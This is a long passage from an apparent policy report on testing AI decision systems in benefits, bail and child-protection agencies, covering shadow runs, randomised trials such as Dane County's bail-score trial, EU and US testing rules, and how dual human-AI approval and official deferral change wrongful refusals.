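The 30% precision describes the system on its own. Under dual control, the number of wrongful refusals depends on what officials do with the 950 wrongful flags. The shadow results would be the same whether officials later rejected 900 of those flags or approved them all. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that officials will catch most of the wrongful flags.

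Officials who catch most of the system's errors can still leave claimants worse off. Suppose they wrongly refused 200 eligible people when they worked without the system. If they now reject 650 of the 950 wrongful flags and approve the other 300, wrongful refusals rise by half. *High Time for Pathology AI* states that silent trials alone cannot establish how showing people the output affects their decisions. Joshi and colleagues want developers to treat an AI system as an intervention and test whether it changes what people do and whether the change helps.

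A randomised trial can test how seeing the system's score affects officials, who still make every decision. The system scores every case, but officials see the score only in randomly chosen cases. Researchers can then compare decisions made with the score to those made without it. They can also estimate how the system would have done alone, because they know its recommendation in every case.

Selective labels seem to stand in the way again. In a bail trial, researchers learn whether a person stays out of trouble only if the judge releases them without bail. The random split gets round this, as an invented trial with 2,000 arrests shows:

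| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, later rearrested | 150 | 130 |
| Released, not rearrested | 600 | 570 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody knows how many people in the cash-bail row would have stayed out of trouble if released. Let *N* be the number of people in each half who would not be rearrested after release. Because chance formed the halves, *N* is about the same in both. With the score withheld, *N* − 600 of these people received cash bail needlessly. With the score shown, *N* − 570 did. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown *N*:

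(*N* − 570) − (*N* − 600) = 30

Showing the score therefore led to 30 more needless bail decisions and 20 fewer releases that ended in a rearrest, although the researchers cannot say how many needless bail decisions there were in either half. If a needless bail decision is *ℓ* times as bad as a release followed by a rearrest, showing the score changes the total harm by 30*ℓ* − 20, so it reduces harm only if *ℓ* is below two thirds.

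Comparing the judge with the system acting alone is less exact. When the judge imposed cash bail and the system would have released the person, nobody can observe how that release would have turned out. Researchers can only work out the best and worst cases, as with the uninvestigated flags. These are close together if the judge and the system mostly agree.

The design assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, so hearing about the score must not change how a defendant behaves. It also assumes that one case does not influence the next. An official who has seen the score on 500 files may start to guess it on the others, which would make the two halves more alike and hide part of the effect. A benefits agency could avoid this by assigning each office to a single condition, but would then need many more claims.

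### The bail trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. The PSA rates from 1 to 6 the risk that an arrested person will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime, and adds a flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without payment. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the court official at a first hearing received the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

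The most recent analysis is the 2025 journal version of the same paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues), which covers 1,891 first arrests. The official's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (70%) when the recommendation was hidden and in 716 of 948 (about 76%) when it was visible. The share of people given cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, which suggests that the recommendation mainly changed who was given cash bail.

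The change did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as needless if the person would not have been rearrested after release on a signature bond. They found no significant difference in needless bail, in releases followed by a rearrest, or in the two combined. This held for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants.

Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more needless bail decisions than the official made. The data favour the official working alone if a needless bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a rearrest. Below that weight, the result is ambiguous, and the data did not favour the recommendation at any weight tested. Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date, was also harsher than the official. It had only the inputs to the PSA, so a stronger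 model might not have done much better.

These results come from interim data on about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Danser, Greiner and colleagues had already reported on the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendation. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% received a signature bond when the official could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. But across all the cases in the trial, new criminal activity occurred in 28% of those where the official could see the score and 27% of those where it was hidden, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

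Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score did not separate risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. The same instrument seems to have done better in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, where the UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports "fair to good levels of predictive validity". A county that relied on validation from another place could have adopted a score that was of little use in its own courts. A local shadow run might have revealed this weakness, at least among the people the court released.

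The other explanation is that bail made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after release on a signature bond but not after, say, low cash bail. Even a perfect risk score could not have prevented much crime if officials could respond only by changing the bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues' accuracy measure does not account for this. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be rearrested after release on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. They acknowledge that their method considers only what would happen under the lenient decision.

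The Dane County trial is weak evidence that officials waste good advice, because the advice may have been poor. But it does show that officials can follow a score more often without making better decisions, which a shadow run could not have shown.

### Evidence to collect before full use

After the random audit, the agency can still test how its officials perform with and without the AI output, without affecting any claimant. It can give them closed files whose correct answers it has established independently, and show the output on only some of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a similar study, in which three pathologists looked for cancer in 167 images of lymph nodes. With AI assistance, their average sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2%, and the average time per image fell from 129 to 58 seconds. The overall gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09),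 and the study did not measure patient outcomes. Such a test could also overstate how well a benefits agency's officials perform, because they may work more carefully when they know someone is studying them than when they have a full queue.

The next step is a pilot that shows officials the system's output for a randomly chosen half of claims. In that half, a refusal needs both the flag and the co-signature. In the other half, officials decide alone, as they did before. The main result should be the share of eligible claimants whom the agency refuses in each half. Suppose this share is 4% without the system and the agency hopes to reduce it to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 5,300 eligible claims in each half. A pilot with 500 claims would probably find no significant difference even if the system had noticeably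 increased the share of eligible claimants refused.

Adjudicators must investigate files from both halves equally thoroughly, without knowing which half each file came from. Otherwise, officials who see a flag may dig deeper and find more ineligible claims, and the agency will conclude that the system improved their judgement when it only made them search harder. The agency should also record how long officials spend on each file and what happens to claimants afterwards, such as whether they win appeals or fail to pay rent. The Texas result suggests that the pilot should last well beyond two months.

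If the system passes, the agency can keep withholding the output in a small random share of cases, perhaps 5%. Corbin and colleagues' software lets hospitals randomise this way and correct for the effect of people acting on the predictions. In a benefits agency, the withheld cases would show whether the system still predicts well and whether officials still decide better with its help. The agency would have to audit these cases too.

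The agency should also commit to waiting for the results. Dane County announced in December 2019 that from 3 January 2020 it would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The researchers still had a two-year follow-up ahead of them, and the county did not hear the final results until January 2024. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says court officials may still use the scores.

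## The ethics and rules of testing on real people's cases

A shadow run should not affect the people whose cases it uses. If nobody sees the output, the decisions on their cases are mostly unaffected. But the agency still processes their data, stores a score about each of them, and has to decide what to do if a score suggests that someone is in danger.

### What happens to the people in a silent run

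Claimants hand over their payslips to get a benefit, but a shadow run uses them to test software. The people in the test bear the risk of a data breach, although any improvement helps those who apply later. The agency can reduce the risk by copying only the data the system would need in live use and deleting the copies when the evaluation ends. Asking for consent is harder because people who distrust the agency may refuse, and the error rate would then describe only those who agreed.

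Scores can also leak. Even if no official opens the evaluation team's files, a claimant may have a legal right to see her own score, and a court may order the agency to produce it. The agency can store the scores under code numbers and give the key linking them to names to one person outside the benefits office. However, making scores harder to trace also makes it harder to help someone whose score is alarming.

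The random audit of flagged claims affects people more directly than any other part of the run. In the earlier example, 158 eligible people were fully investigated because the system had flagged them, and such an investigation is itself an adverse decision. The agency can reduce the harm by starting with records it already holds and continuing payments during the audit. If it also audits some unflagged claims, getting an audit letter no longer means that a person is under suspicion.

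The agency also has to decide in advance what happens to the 42 people whom the auditors found ineligible. If it stops their benefits, the run has affected them, even though the decision rests on independent evidence. Adjudicators will also find eligible people whom officials refused. The agency should correct these refusals at once, which won't distort the results as long as the log keeps the original decision.

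### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

In November 2014, officials at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development sent their new minister, Anne Tolley, a plan to test a model that predicted child abuse and neglect. They wanted to score all roughly 60,000 children born in 2015 and check over two years whether those with high scores came to harm. A team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan had developed the original model from government records. It used 132 facts about each family, such as how long a caregiver had received unemployment benefit.

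Tolley wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the briefing and stopped the study. According to *Governing by Algorithm* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), she mistakenly thought the ministry intended to withhold services from high-risk children for two years. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* states that the police and the child protection service would have kept acting on every report about a child.

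A clearer briefing could have dealt with that misunderstanding, but there was a better objection. The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive Modelling* gives a second account, in which the minister worried that officials would produce risk scores in real time and do nothing beyond providing the usual services. The child protection service mostly responds when someone reports a concern, so a baby with a very high score whom nobody had reported might get no extra help. According to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), the briefing had itself warned that the system could hold information about such a child without anyone acting on it.

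Tim Dare, a philosopher who had reviewed the ethics of the model for the ministry, defended the study in an article reprinted with Crampton's column *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*. He argued that the children would have received the same services without the study, and that the government would have collected the data anyway. He accepted that the researchers probably could not get consent from so many families, and that records of verified abuse miss some abuse, but he wanted an ethics committee to weigh these problems. The ministry had applied to one, then withdrew the application on Tolley's instruction before the committee considered it.

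The ministry also had scientific reasons for using live cases. It wanted to know whether records arrived quickly enough to be useful, and whether it could link them to the right child. It also planned to check how many of the babies with high scores were already known to health services as needing help, because even an accurate model adds little if it finds only babies whom nurses already know about.

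McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that the two academics the ministry asked to review the study disagreed. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work, called the project "very compelling", though he said prediction was pointless unless effective services followed. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, wanted the whole study stopped. He thought it would do nothing about the causes of abuse, such as poverty, and noted that even the 1% of children at highest risk would probably not suffer abuse.

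Vaithianathan did not support the silent study either. She told RNZ that children would come to harm while officials watched, and that nobody would be able to explain why the government had known of the risk at birth and done nothing. She doubted that the study would teach researchers more than old data had. She would rather have put the tool into use and studied closely whether it reduced abuse.

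The ministry had tested the model on children born in 2007. Of the 5% with the highest scores, 31% had a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five, according to the Otago Daily Times' *CYF in child abuse predictor trial*. If the model did equally well on 60,000 births, it would pick out 3,000 babies. About 930 of them would have such a finding by age five and 2,070 would not, although some of the 2,070 would suffer abuse that nobody detected. Officials with that list could not have claimed to be unaware of the risk, but if they had acted on every name, they would have intervened in about two thousand families with no finding of maltreatment by age five.

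Whether it is acceptable to withhold such an alarm depends heavily on what help is available. Withholding a child's score for two years does little harm if no effective help exists, but it is very hard to justify if it does. An official working group had advised against using the model to find unreported children until services had the capacity to respond and there was better evidence that early identification improved outcomes. Tolley seems to have been wrong about the services but right to ask what would happen to the babies with the highest scores. The ministry could partly answer her, since an independent safety board could have required intervention in cases such as those of very high risk. Tolley stopped the study before the ethics committee could judge whether that was enough.

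The ministry then planned a much smaller test in which social workers would decide eight closed, anonymised cases, some with the score and some without. The ministry would compare their decisions with those of an expert panel. This avoided the problem of warnings that no one acts on, but eight old cases cannot show how well a model predicts harm to newborns.

Crampton blames Tolley's decision for denying New Zealand a tool that later succeeded in the United States, where he says a randomised trial found that it cut children's hospitalisations by a third. But that trial tested what happened when staff used the scores, so it is better evidence for Vaithianathan's proposal than for the silent study.

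### When someone has to act on a withheld alarm

In a benefits agency, a flag is a reason to take money away, so withholding it protects the claimant. The duty to act on a withheld alarm is much stronger in medicine and child protection, where the alarm may be the only sign that a person needs help. That duty also depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. In the first Toronto kidney trial, acting on every alarm would have meant following up every scan, whether or not the kidney was obstructed.

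One response is to make an exception to withholding the test results. Before the run, the agency decides which scores or findings are too serious to ignore and names someone outside the team deciding the cases to receive them. That person reads the file and, if the facts themselves are worrying, reports them through the usual channel without mentioning the score. Growing Up in New Zealand, a study that has followed 7,000 children since before birth, had a similar practice. Its director, Susan Morton, told RNZ that her team made sure key services were involved with families who seemed to be at risk.

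Intervening during a silent trial makes its results less certain. Suppose the New Zealand board had intervened for the 1% of babies with the highest scores, or 600 children. Nobody could have known what would have happened to them without the intervention. Because they would have made up a fifth of the 3,000 flagged babies, the highest and lowest possible values for precision would have been 20 percentage points apart. This uncertainty is acceptable when the alternative might be a child's death. But if the rule for intervening applies to a large share of cases, the agency is running a pilot and should treat it as one.

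The agency can avoid holding a live alarm by delaying the scoring. It saves a dated copy of each file as it stood when the official decided the case, and runs the frozen model on the copies only after the outcomes are known. The copies still show which records were missing at the time, but this method does not test the live software. The objection that the agency is choosing not to know about people in danger is strong only if there is already good evidence that the model works. In that case, the agency should probably be planning a closely monitored pilot.

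Fully retrospective scoring uses cases that closed before the test began. Longo and colleagues say the most common ethical route for early AI studies is to use old records with identifying details removed. This is a sensible first step, but it brings back the weaknesses of testing on old data.

The New Zealand ministry also proposed a way to limit alarms in live use. On what McLean calls an "ask and answer" basis, the system would combine a child's records only after someone had reported a concern and a social worker had asked for the information. There would be no list of high-risk children for staff to leak or ignore. But the system was originally meant to find children whom nobody had reported, and it could no longer do that.

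An ethics committee can judge whether these safeguards are adequate only if the agency submits the project. An agency might describe a shadow run as software testing and never apply. New Zealand's ministry did apply, but it asked the committee to consider the application in secret, and the public learned of the plan only in July 2015. If the researchers could not ask 60,000 families for consent, they at least owed the families a public explanation before scoring began.

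### The EU's rules on real-world tests

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption remains in the 2026 text. But according to the firm's earlier markup, *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

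Article 60 sets conditions for such tests when they take place outside a regulatory sandbox, a test environment that a public authority supervises. It covers systems that the Act treats as high-risk because of their purpose, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains. These include systems used in migration and in access to essential services. In the version adopted in 2024, the main conditions are:

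- The provider, meaning the organisation responsible for developing the system, submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has to approve it. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the approval counts as given unless national law rules this out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
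- People in the test give informed consent under Article 61 after learning about its purpose, its duration and their right to refuse. They can withdraw at any time and ask the provider to delete their data.
- The provider must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Law enforcement tests do not require consent where asking for it would prevent the test. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. Benefits agencies have no equivalent exception.

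One can reasonably argue that a fully silent run does not count as testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 protects people who "participate" in a test, and a claimant whose file passes through a hidden system hardly participates in it. The requirement to make outputs reversible also serves little purpose if nobody acts on them.

The argument that a shadow run counts as testing under Article 60 seems stronger. A shadow run uses live cases, tests the system for its intended purpose and gathers data on whether it works, so it fits the definition closely. The law-enforcement exception supports this reading because it requires that the test have no negative effect on anyone, yet the other conditions still apply. Article 60 therefore evidently covers harmless tests too. An agency planning a shadow run should ask the authority before it starts.

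If Article 60 does apply, it makes a good shadow run difficult. Consent limits the run to volunteers, who may differ from other claimants in ways that affect the error rate. Volunteers can also withdraw, which can remove their cases from the log. The invented agency would need the extension to the time limit to collect enough claims from such a small group. It could avoid some of these problems by scoring saved files after the claims are decided, which looks more like laboratory testing. It would still need a lawful basis for using the data, because EU data protection law applies alongside the AI Act.

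The 2026 amendments added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in certain regulated products, such as vehicles and aircraft. The new testing provisions became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. They do not help an agency that wants to test a system for benefit claims.

Another amendment, which delays the AI Act's high-risk rules, may matter more to such an agency. The rules for systems in fields such as migration and essential services now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, an agency can put such a system into live use without meeting those requirements, so it has less reason under the Act to test the system first.

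### The US rules for federal agencies

The main rules for U.S. federal agencies are in M-25-21, the OMB memorandum that defines high-impact AI. It requires agencies to test a high-impact system before deployment and to prepare plans for reducing its risks. Both the tests and the plans should reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. An agency without access to a vendor's model can query it and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

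The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, but that person still works for the agency, which may want the project to go ahead. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. That signature covers the whole system, while a co-signature under dual control covers one decision about one person.

M-25-21 encourages agencies to test the AI they buy in real-world conditions, but does not require shadow mode, in which the output is hidden from staff. An agency could apparently meet the memo's testing requirement with old data alone. Such a test would have missed the image-format fault in the Toronto kidney model.

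Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt in and out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption is a weak point in the rules because the memorandum sets no maximum number of cases or months. An agency could start affecting people's claims before completing the testing that full deployment requires.

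The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

The public learns little from the required reports. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer the questions about risk only for high-impact systems in full use, so a system in a pilot or an earlier stage can appear on the public list without those answers. Even for a system in full use, the question about pre-deployment testing is multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested the system without publishing its error rate. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it to challenge a refusal.

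Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using noncompliant systems. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had met all the requirements, and listed one high-impact system. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered the risk questions for 90 high-impact systems in use. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

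Other agencies' answers did not fully match their published lists. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but the agency's list showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some high-impact systems as not high-impact. Two of these were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the change may well have been correct, but it removed the duty to comply with the rules for high-impact systems.

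The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated lists and did not respond to FedScoop. They include some of the departments whose decisions matter most to individuals. Homeland Security uses a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people during law enforcement operations, and CMS, which runs WISeR, is part of Health and Human Services. People affected by these systems could not tell from the public record whether anyone had tested the systems. A missing list does not prove that a department skipped the tests, and some departments may have published theirs since April.

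## How requiring two approvals changes the errors

Under dual control, a benefits agency refuses a claim only if the system flags it and an official co-signs the refusal. How well the rule protects claimants depends on how often the system and the official make the same mistake about the same person.

### The two-person rule and the four-eyes principle

The US military's two-person rule, described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, requires at least two people to be present whenever someone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both need a security clearance and a certificate of personal reliability, and both must know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) bars two people who have only interim certification from forming a team. A violation occurs as soon as a lone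 person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they do not.

Banks use a looser version, the four-eyes principle. The Basel Core Principles, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), use this term for a group of controls that includes double signatures and the separation of duties. According to older BIS guidance, supervisors who review major losses typically find that one person held conflicting duties. For example, a trader who also keeps the records of trades can conceal losses. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* distinguishes a second signature from a stricter form in which both people must be present together. Dual control with an AI system is closer to the second signature, since the official may sign days after the system produces its output.

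Both rules guard against one person who is dishonest or mistaken. They work because the second person can see what the first is doing and object.

An AI output can do only part of a second approver's job. It stops an official with a grudge from refusing a claim that the system has not flagged. But the system cannot detect that the official misread a payslip or signed without opening the file. Of the two, only the official can check the other's work, and only if she has the time and the evidence. If she also entered the claimant's income into the system, she is confirming a flag based on a figure she supplied. Banks separate duties to avoid this kind of conflict.

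A single model scores all 10,000 claims, so one fault can recur on every claim of the same type, whereas two careless officials will often make different mistakes.

A second signature in a bank mainly protects the bank's money, whereas dual control over refusals protects claimants. Requiring two approvals for a refusal does not stop an official from paying an ineligible friend, because she can decline to sign the refusal.

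### Four ways to arrange the approvals

An agency can combine the AI output and the human judgement in several ways. The workloads below are for the invented agency, whose system flags 1,350 of 10,000 claims:

| Arrangement | What officials know when they judge | Human assessments needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags a claim and an official signs | That the system flagged it | 1,350 |
| The system and an official judge separately, and both must support refusal | Only the file | 10,000 |
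| An official proposes a refusal and the AI output must support it | Only the file | 10,000 |
| The system flags a claim and two officials sign | That the system flagged it, and perhaps what the other official decided | Up to 2,700 |

In the second arrangement, the official carries out a *blind review*, assessing the case before seeing the AI output or without seeing it at all. Hiding the score does not make the review blind if she receives only flagged files, because she can infer that the system flagged each one.

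In the third arrangement, the system can veto an official's refusal. Suppose it would have flagged 95 of the 200 eligible people whom the invented agency's officials wrongly refused without it. The other 105 refusals would then fail because the system had not flagged those people. But officials may propose refusals less carefully because they expect the system to catch their mistakes.

The Medicare programme WISeR resembles the first arrangement when a company's AI suggests the refusal. EU law requires the fourth for some biometric matches, which two people must verify.

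If officials judged every file as they would without the system, the first three arrangements would produce the same refusals. In practice, the results differ because the order of the steps affects how officials judge.

### What happens to the 1,350 flags

Take the first arrangement. Of the 1,350 flags, 400 are right and 950 are wrongful. Suppose an official assesses every flagged file herself, and upholds 80% of the right flags and 10% of the wrongful ones:

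right refusals = 400 × 0.80 = 320

wrongful refusals = 950 × 0.10 = 95

The agency makes 415 adverse decisions, and 77% of them are right, compared with 30% of the flags. The official makes mistakes, but she prevents 855 wrongful refusals.

But she also drops 80 correct flags. The agency now refuses 320 of the 500 ineligible claims, so overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in the 1980s for organisations that screen proposals. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) summarises the trade-off: requiring unanimity lets fewer bad proposals through but rejects more good ones. In a benefits agency, the "proposal" is to refuse a claim.

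These results assume that the official assesses every file. The *deferral rate* is the share of cases in which she adopts the AI output without assessing the case. Call it *d*. Let *R* be the number of right flags and *W* the number of wrongful ones, and let *r* and *w* be the shares of each that she upholds when she does assess the file. Then:

right refusals = *R* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *r*]

wrongful refusals = *W* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *w*]

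With the agency's figures, there are 320 + 80*d* correct refusals and 95 + 855*d* wrongful ones, where *d* is the rate of deferral. Each additional ten percentage points of deferral adds 8 correct refusals and about 86 wrongful ones.

| Deferral rate | Right refusals | Wrongful refusals | Total | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 320 | 95 | 415 | 77% |
| 25% | 340 | 309 | 649 | 52% |
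| 50% | 360 | 523 | 883 | 41% |
| 90% | 392 | 865 | 1,257 | 31% |
| 100% | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 30% |

At a deferral rate of 90%, every refusal still carries a signature, but the official prevents only about 85 of the 950 wrongful refusals. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls this "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system". Even modest deferral can cancel the benefit. Officials working without the system wrongly refused 200 people, and the agency wrongly refuses more than that once the deferral rate exceeds about 12%.

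The formula treats deferral as equally likely on correct and wrongful flags. If the official defers mainly on very high scores, and those flags are more often correct, there will be fewer wrongful refusals than the formula predicts. If she defers on long, confusing files, there may be more, since those are probably also the files the system gets wrong.

### How deferral shows up in the agency's figures

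An agency cannot detect deferral by checking whether officials were right when they rejected a flag, because the rejections come only from files they assessed. An official who assesses every file rejects 935 flags, and 855 of those rejections (91%) are correct. If she defers on 90% of files, she rejects about 94 flags, and 91% of those rejections are still correct.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a test called human correction, which has a similar limit. An official passes if the AI output is more likely to be wrong than right in the cases where she overrides it. The official in the example passes at any deferral rate below 100%.

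Even so, clinicians failed this test in four of the seven medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, because their rejections of the AI output did not remove more errors than they added. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four, but it was simulated, so the result may not apply to real systems. The test also counts both kinds of error equally. An official who rejects three correct flags to prevent two wrongful refusals fails it, although claimants might reasonably want her to continue.

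The share of flags that officials uphold is more informative. It is 31% when the official assesses every file and 93% when she defers on nine in ten. An agency that ran a proper shadow test already knows that only about 30% of flags are right, so a 93% approval rate should alarm it.

Adding a second signer helps much less if both officials defer to the AI system. If both assess every file and their mistakes are unrelated, wrongful refusals fall from 95 to about 10, although correct refusals also fall, from 320 to 256. If each defers on 90% of files, the second signer reduces wrongful refusals only from 865 to about 787.

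Two officials' mistakes are also likely to be correlated. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, reanalysed six datasets in which people and machines had judged the same cases, on subjects from skin cancer to criminal rearrest. In five of them, people's judgements resembled other people's more than the machine's. A second official's judgement may therefore be less independent than assumed in the arithmetic.

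### When the system and the official disagree

An official who assesses every file disagrees with the system on 935 of the 1,350 flags, and those refusals do not take effect. The agency can keep investigating these cases, but it should pay in the meantime.

Another option is to have a person and a machine judge separately and a second person settle any disagreement. Berger and colleagues tested this on six datasets. In all six, it was more accurate than a majority vote among three people, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. However, it was consistently less accurate than the machine alone.

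Overall accuracy is a poor guide for a benefits agency because it treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. Suppose a second official, as reliable as the first, reviews the 935 disputed flags as a tiebreaker. She upholds 64 of the 80 correct flags that the first official dropped, along with about 86 of the 855 wrongful ones. The totals rise to 384 correct refusals and about 181 wrongful ones. Her review nearly restores the system's original sensitivity but nearly doubles the number of people wrongly refused. The extra review is worthwhile only if paying an ineligible claim is at least a third worse than refusing an eligible one.

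The same comparison explains why an agency might require two approvals only for adverse decisions. Li and Hai prove that, for a fixed group of judges, the best number of required approvals stays the same or rises as wrongly accepting a proposal becomes more harmful or bad proposals become more common. Both conditions favour a strict rule for proposed refusals. A wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home, and 950 of the 1,350 proposed refusals are wrong. Review by an official who assesses every file prevents 855 wrongful refusals and lets 80 more ineligible claims through. The review therefore does more good than harm unless an ineligible payment is more than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

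Suppose the agency required two approvals for every decision and refused any claim that lacked either one. An eligible person would then receive the benefit only if the system raised no flag and the official approved. The 950 people wrongly flagged by the system would lose the benefit, as would the 105 whom only the officials would have refused. That makes 1,055 wrongful refusals, compared with 95 when only refusals need two approvals. For claimants, requiring two approvals for every decision is much worse than having no AI system, even though it sounds cautious.

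The rule has to require two approvals for the decision that would harm the person. In Allegheny County, requiring both the model and an official to support each rent payment would make help harder to get. Dual control there would instead let the county turn a tenant away only if both supported the refusal.

If the rule applies only to refusals, the agency still pays the 100 ineligible claims that the system missed. It can look for these in a random audit after payment, when an auditor's mistake is less likely to leave someone without income.

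### Shared mistakes without deference

An official can assess every file carefully and still repeat the system's mistakes, because files that mislead the model often mislead people too. In the example, officials working alone wrongly refused 200 of 9,500 eligible claims, or about 2%. If their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would also uphold about 2% of the 950 wrongful flags, or 20. The example assumes they uphold 95, which already allows for some shared mistakes.

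Reliability engineers call the equivalent problem *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define it as several failures that result from one shared cause, and warn that it can undo the benefit of a backup. Suppose a power plant has two pumps, and each fails on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together on one occasion in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together about 11 times as often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience at nuclear plants that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

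Engineers therefore look for what the components share, such as a design or a maintenance crew. In a benefits agency, the most obvious shared element is the data. Suppose an employer reports the same wages twice. The model flags the claim because the income looks too high, and the official sees the same inflated figure in the same database. If errors like this cause 190 of the 950 wrongful flags, she upholds all 190 even if she never defers to the model. She also upholds 10% of the other 760, for a total of 266 wrongful refusals instead of 95.

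The deferral formula would also give 266 refusals at a rate of 20%, so the agency cannot tell from the totals alone which problem it has. Giving the official more time per file would help with deferral, but however long she had, she could not detect the duplicated wages without seeing a payslip or calling the employer.

Prejudice can also lead the model and the official to make the same error. If past officials were too quick to disbelieve self-employed people, a model trained on their decisions will tend to flag self-employed claimants. An official who learned the job in the same office may find those flags convincing.

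AI-written summaries create a newer version of the problem. Suppose a language model condenses a 60-page file into one page and leaves out a letter that explains a large bank deposit. An official who sees only that page may reason well and still refuse an eligible person. If the model that raises the flag also uses that summary, the same omission can cause both the mistaken flag and the mistaken refusal.

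Agreement can also make officials too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats her own evidence and the AI output as independent when they overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. In the duplicated-wages case, the official sees a high score and a high income and takes each to confirm the other, although both come from the same wrong record.

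A second AI model does not necessarily solve this. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether items such as claims, programs and mathematical solutions were correct, and estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind each pair of models' votes. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. For repeated runs of the same model, the median was 1.00, so asking one model twice added almost nothing. In Li and Hai's formula, two judges who each wrongly approve 25% of bad proposals will both approve the same bad one 6% of the time if they are independent, but about 13% of the time at a correlation of 0.6. As the correlation approaches 1, this rate approaches the 25% of a single judge. These measurements come from language models, and the correlation between a model and a benefits official could be higher or lower.

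Nuclear weapons use a better approach. According to the Department of Defense, two independent safety switches, called stronglinks, prevent a weapon from detonating until both open. One opens only after a person enters a signal that the weapon cannot store. The other typically opens only when sensors detect the expected flight path. Because the switches respond to different evidence, a flaw that defeats one may not defeat the other. A benefits agency could do the same by giving the official some evidence that the model never received, such as a conversation with the claimant.

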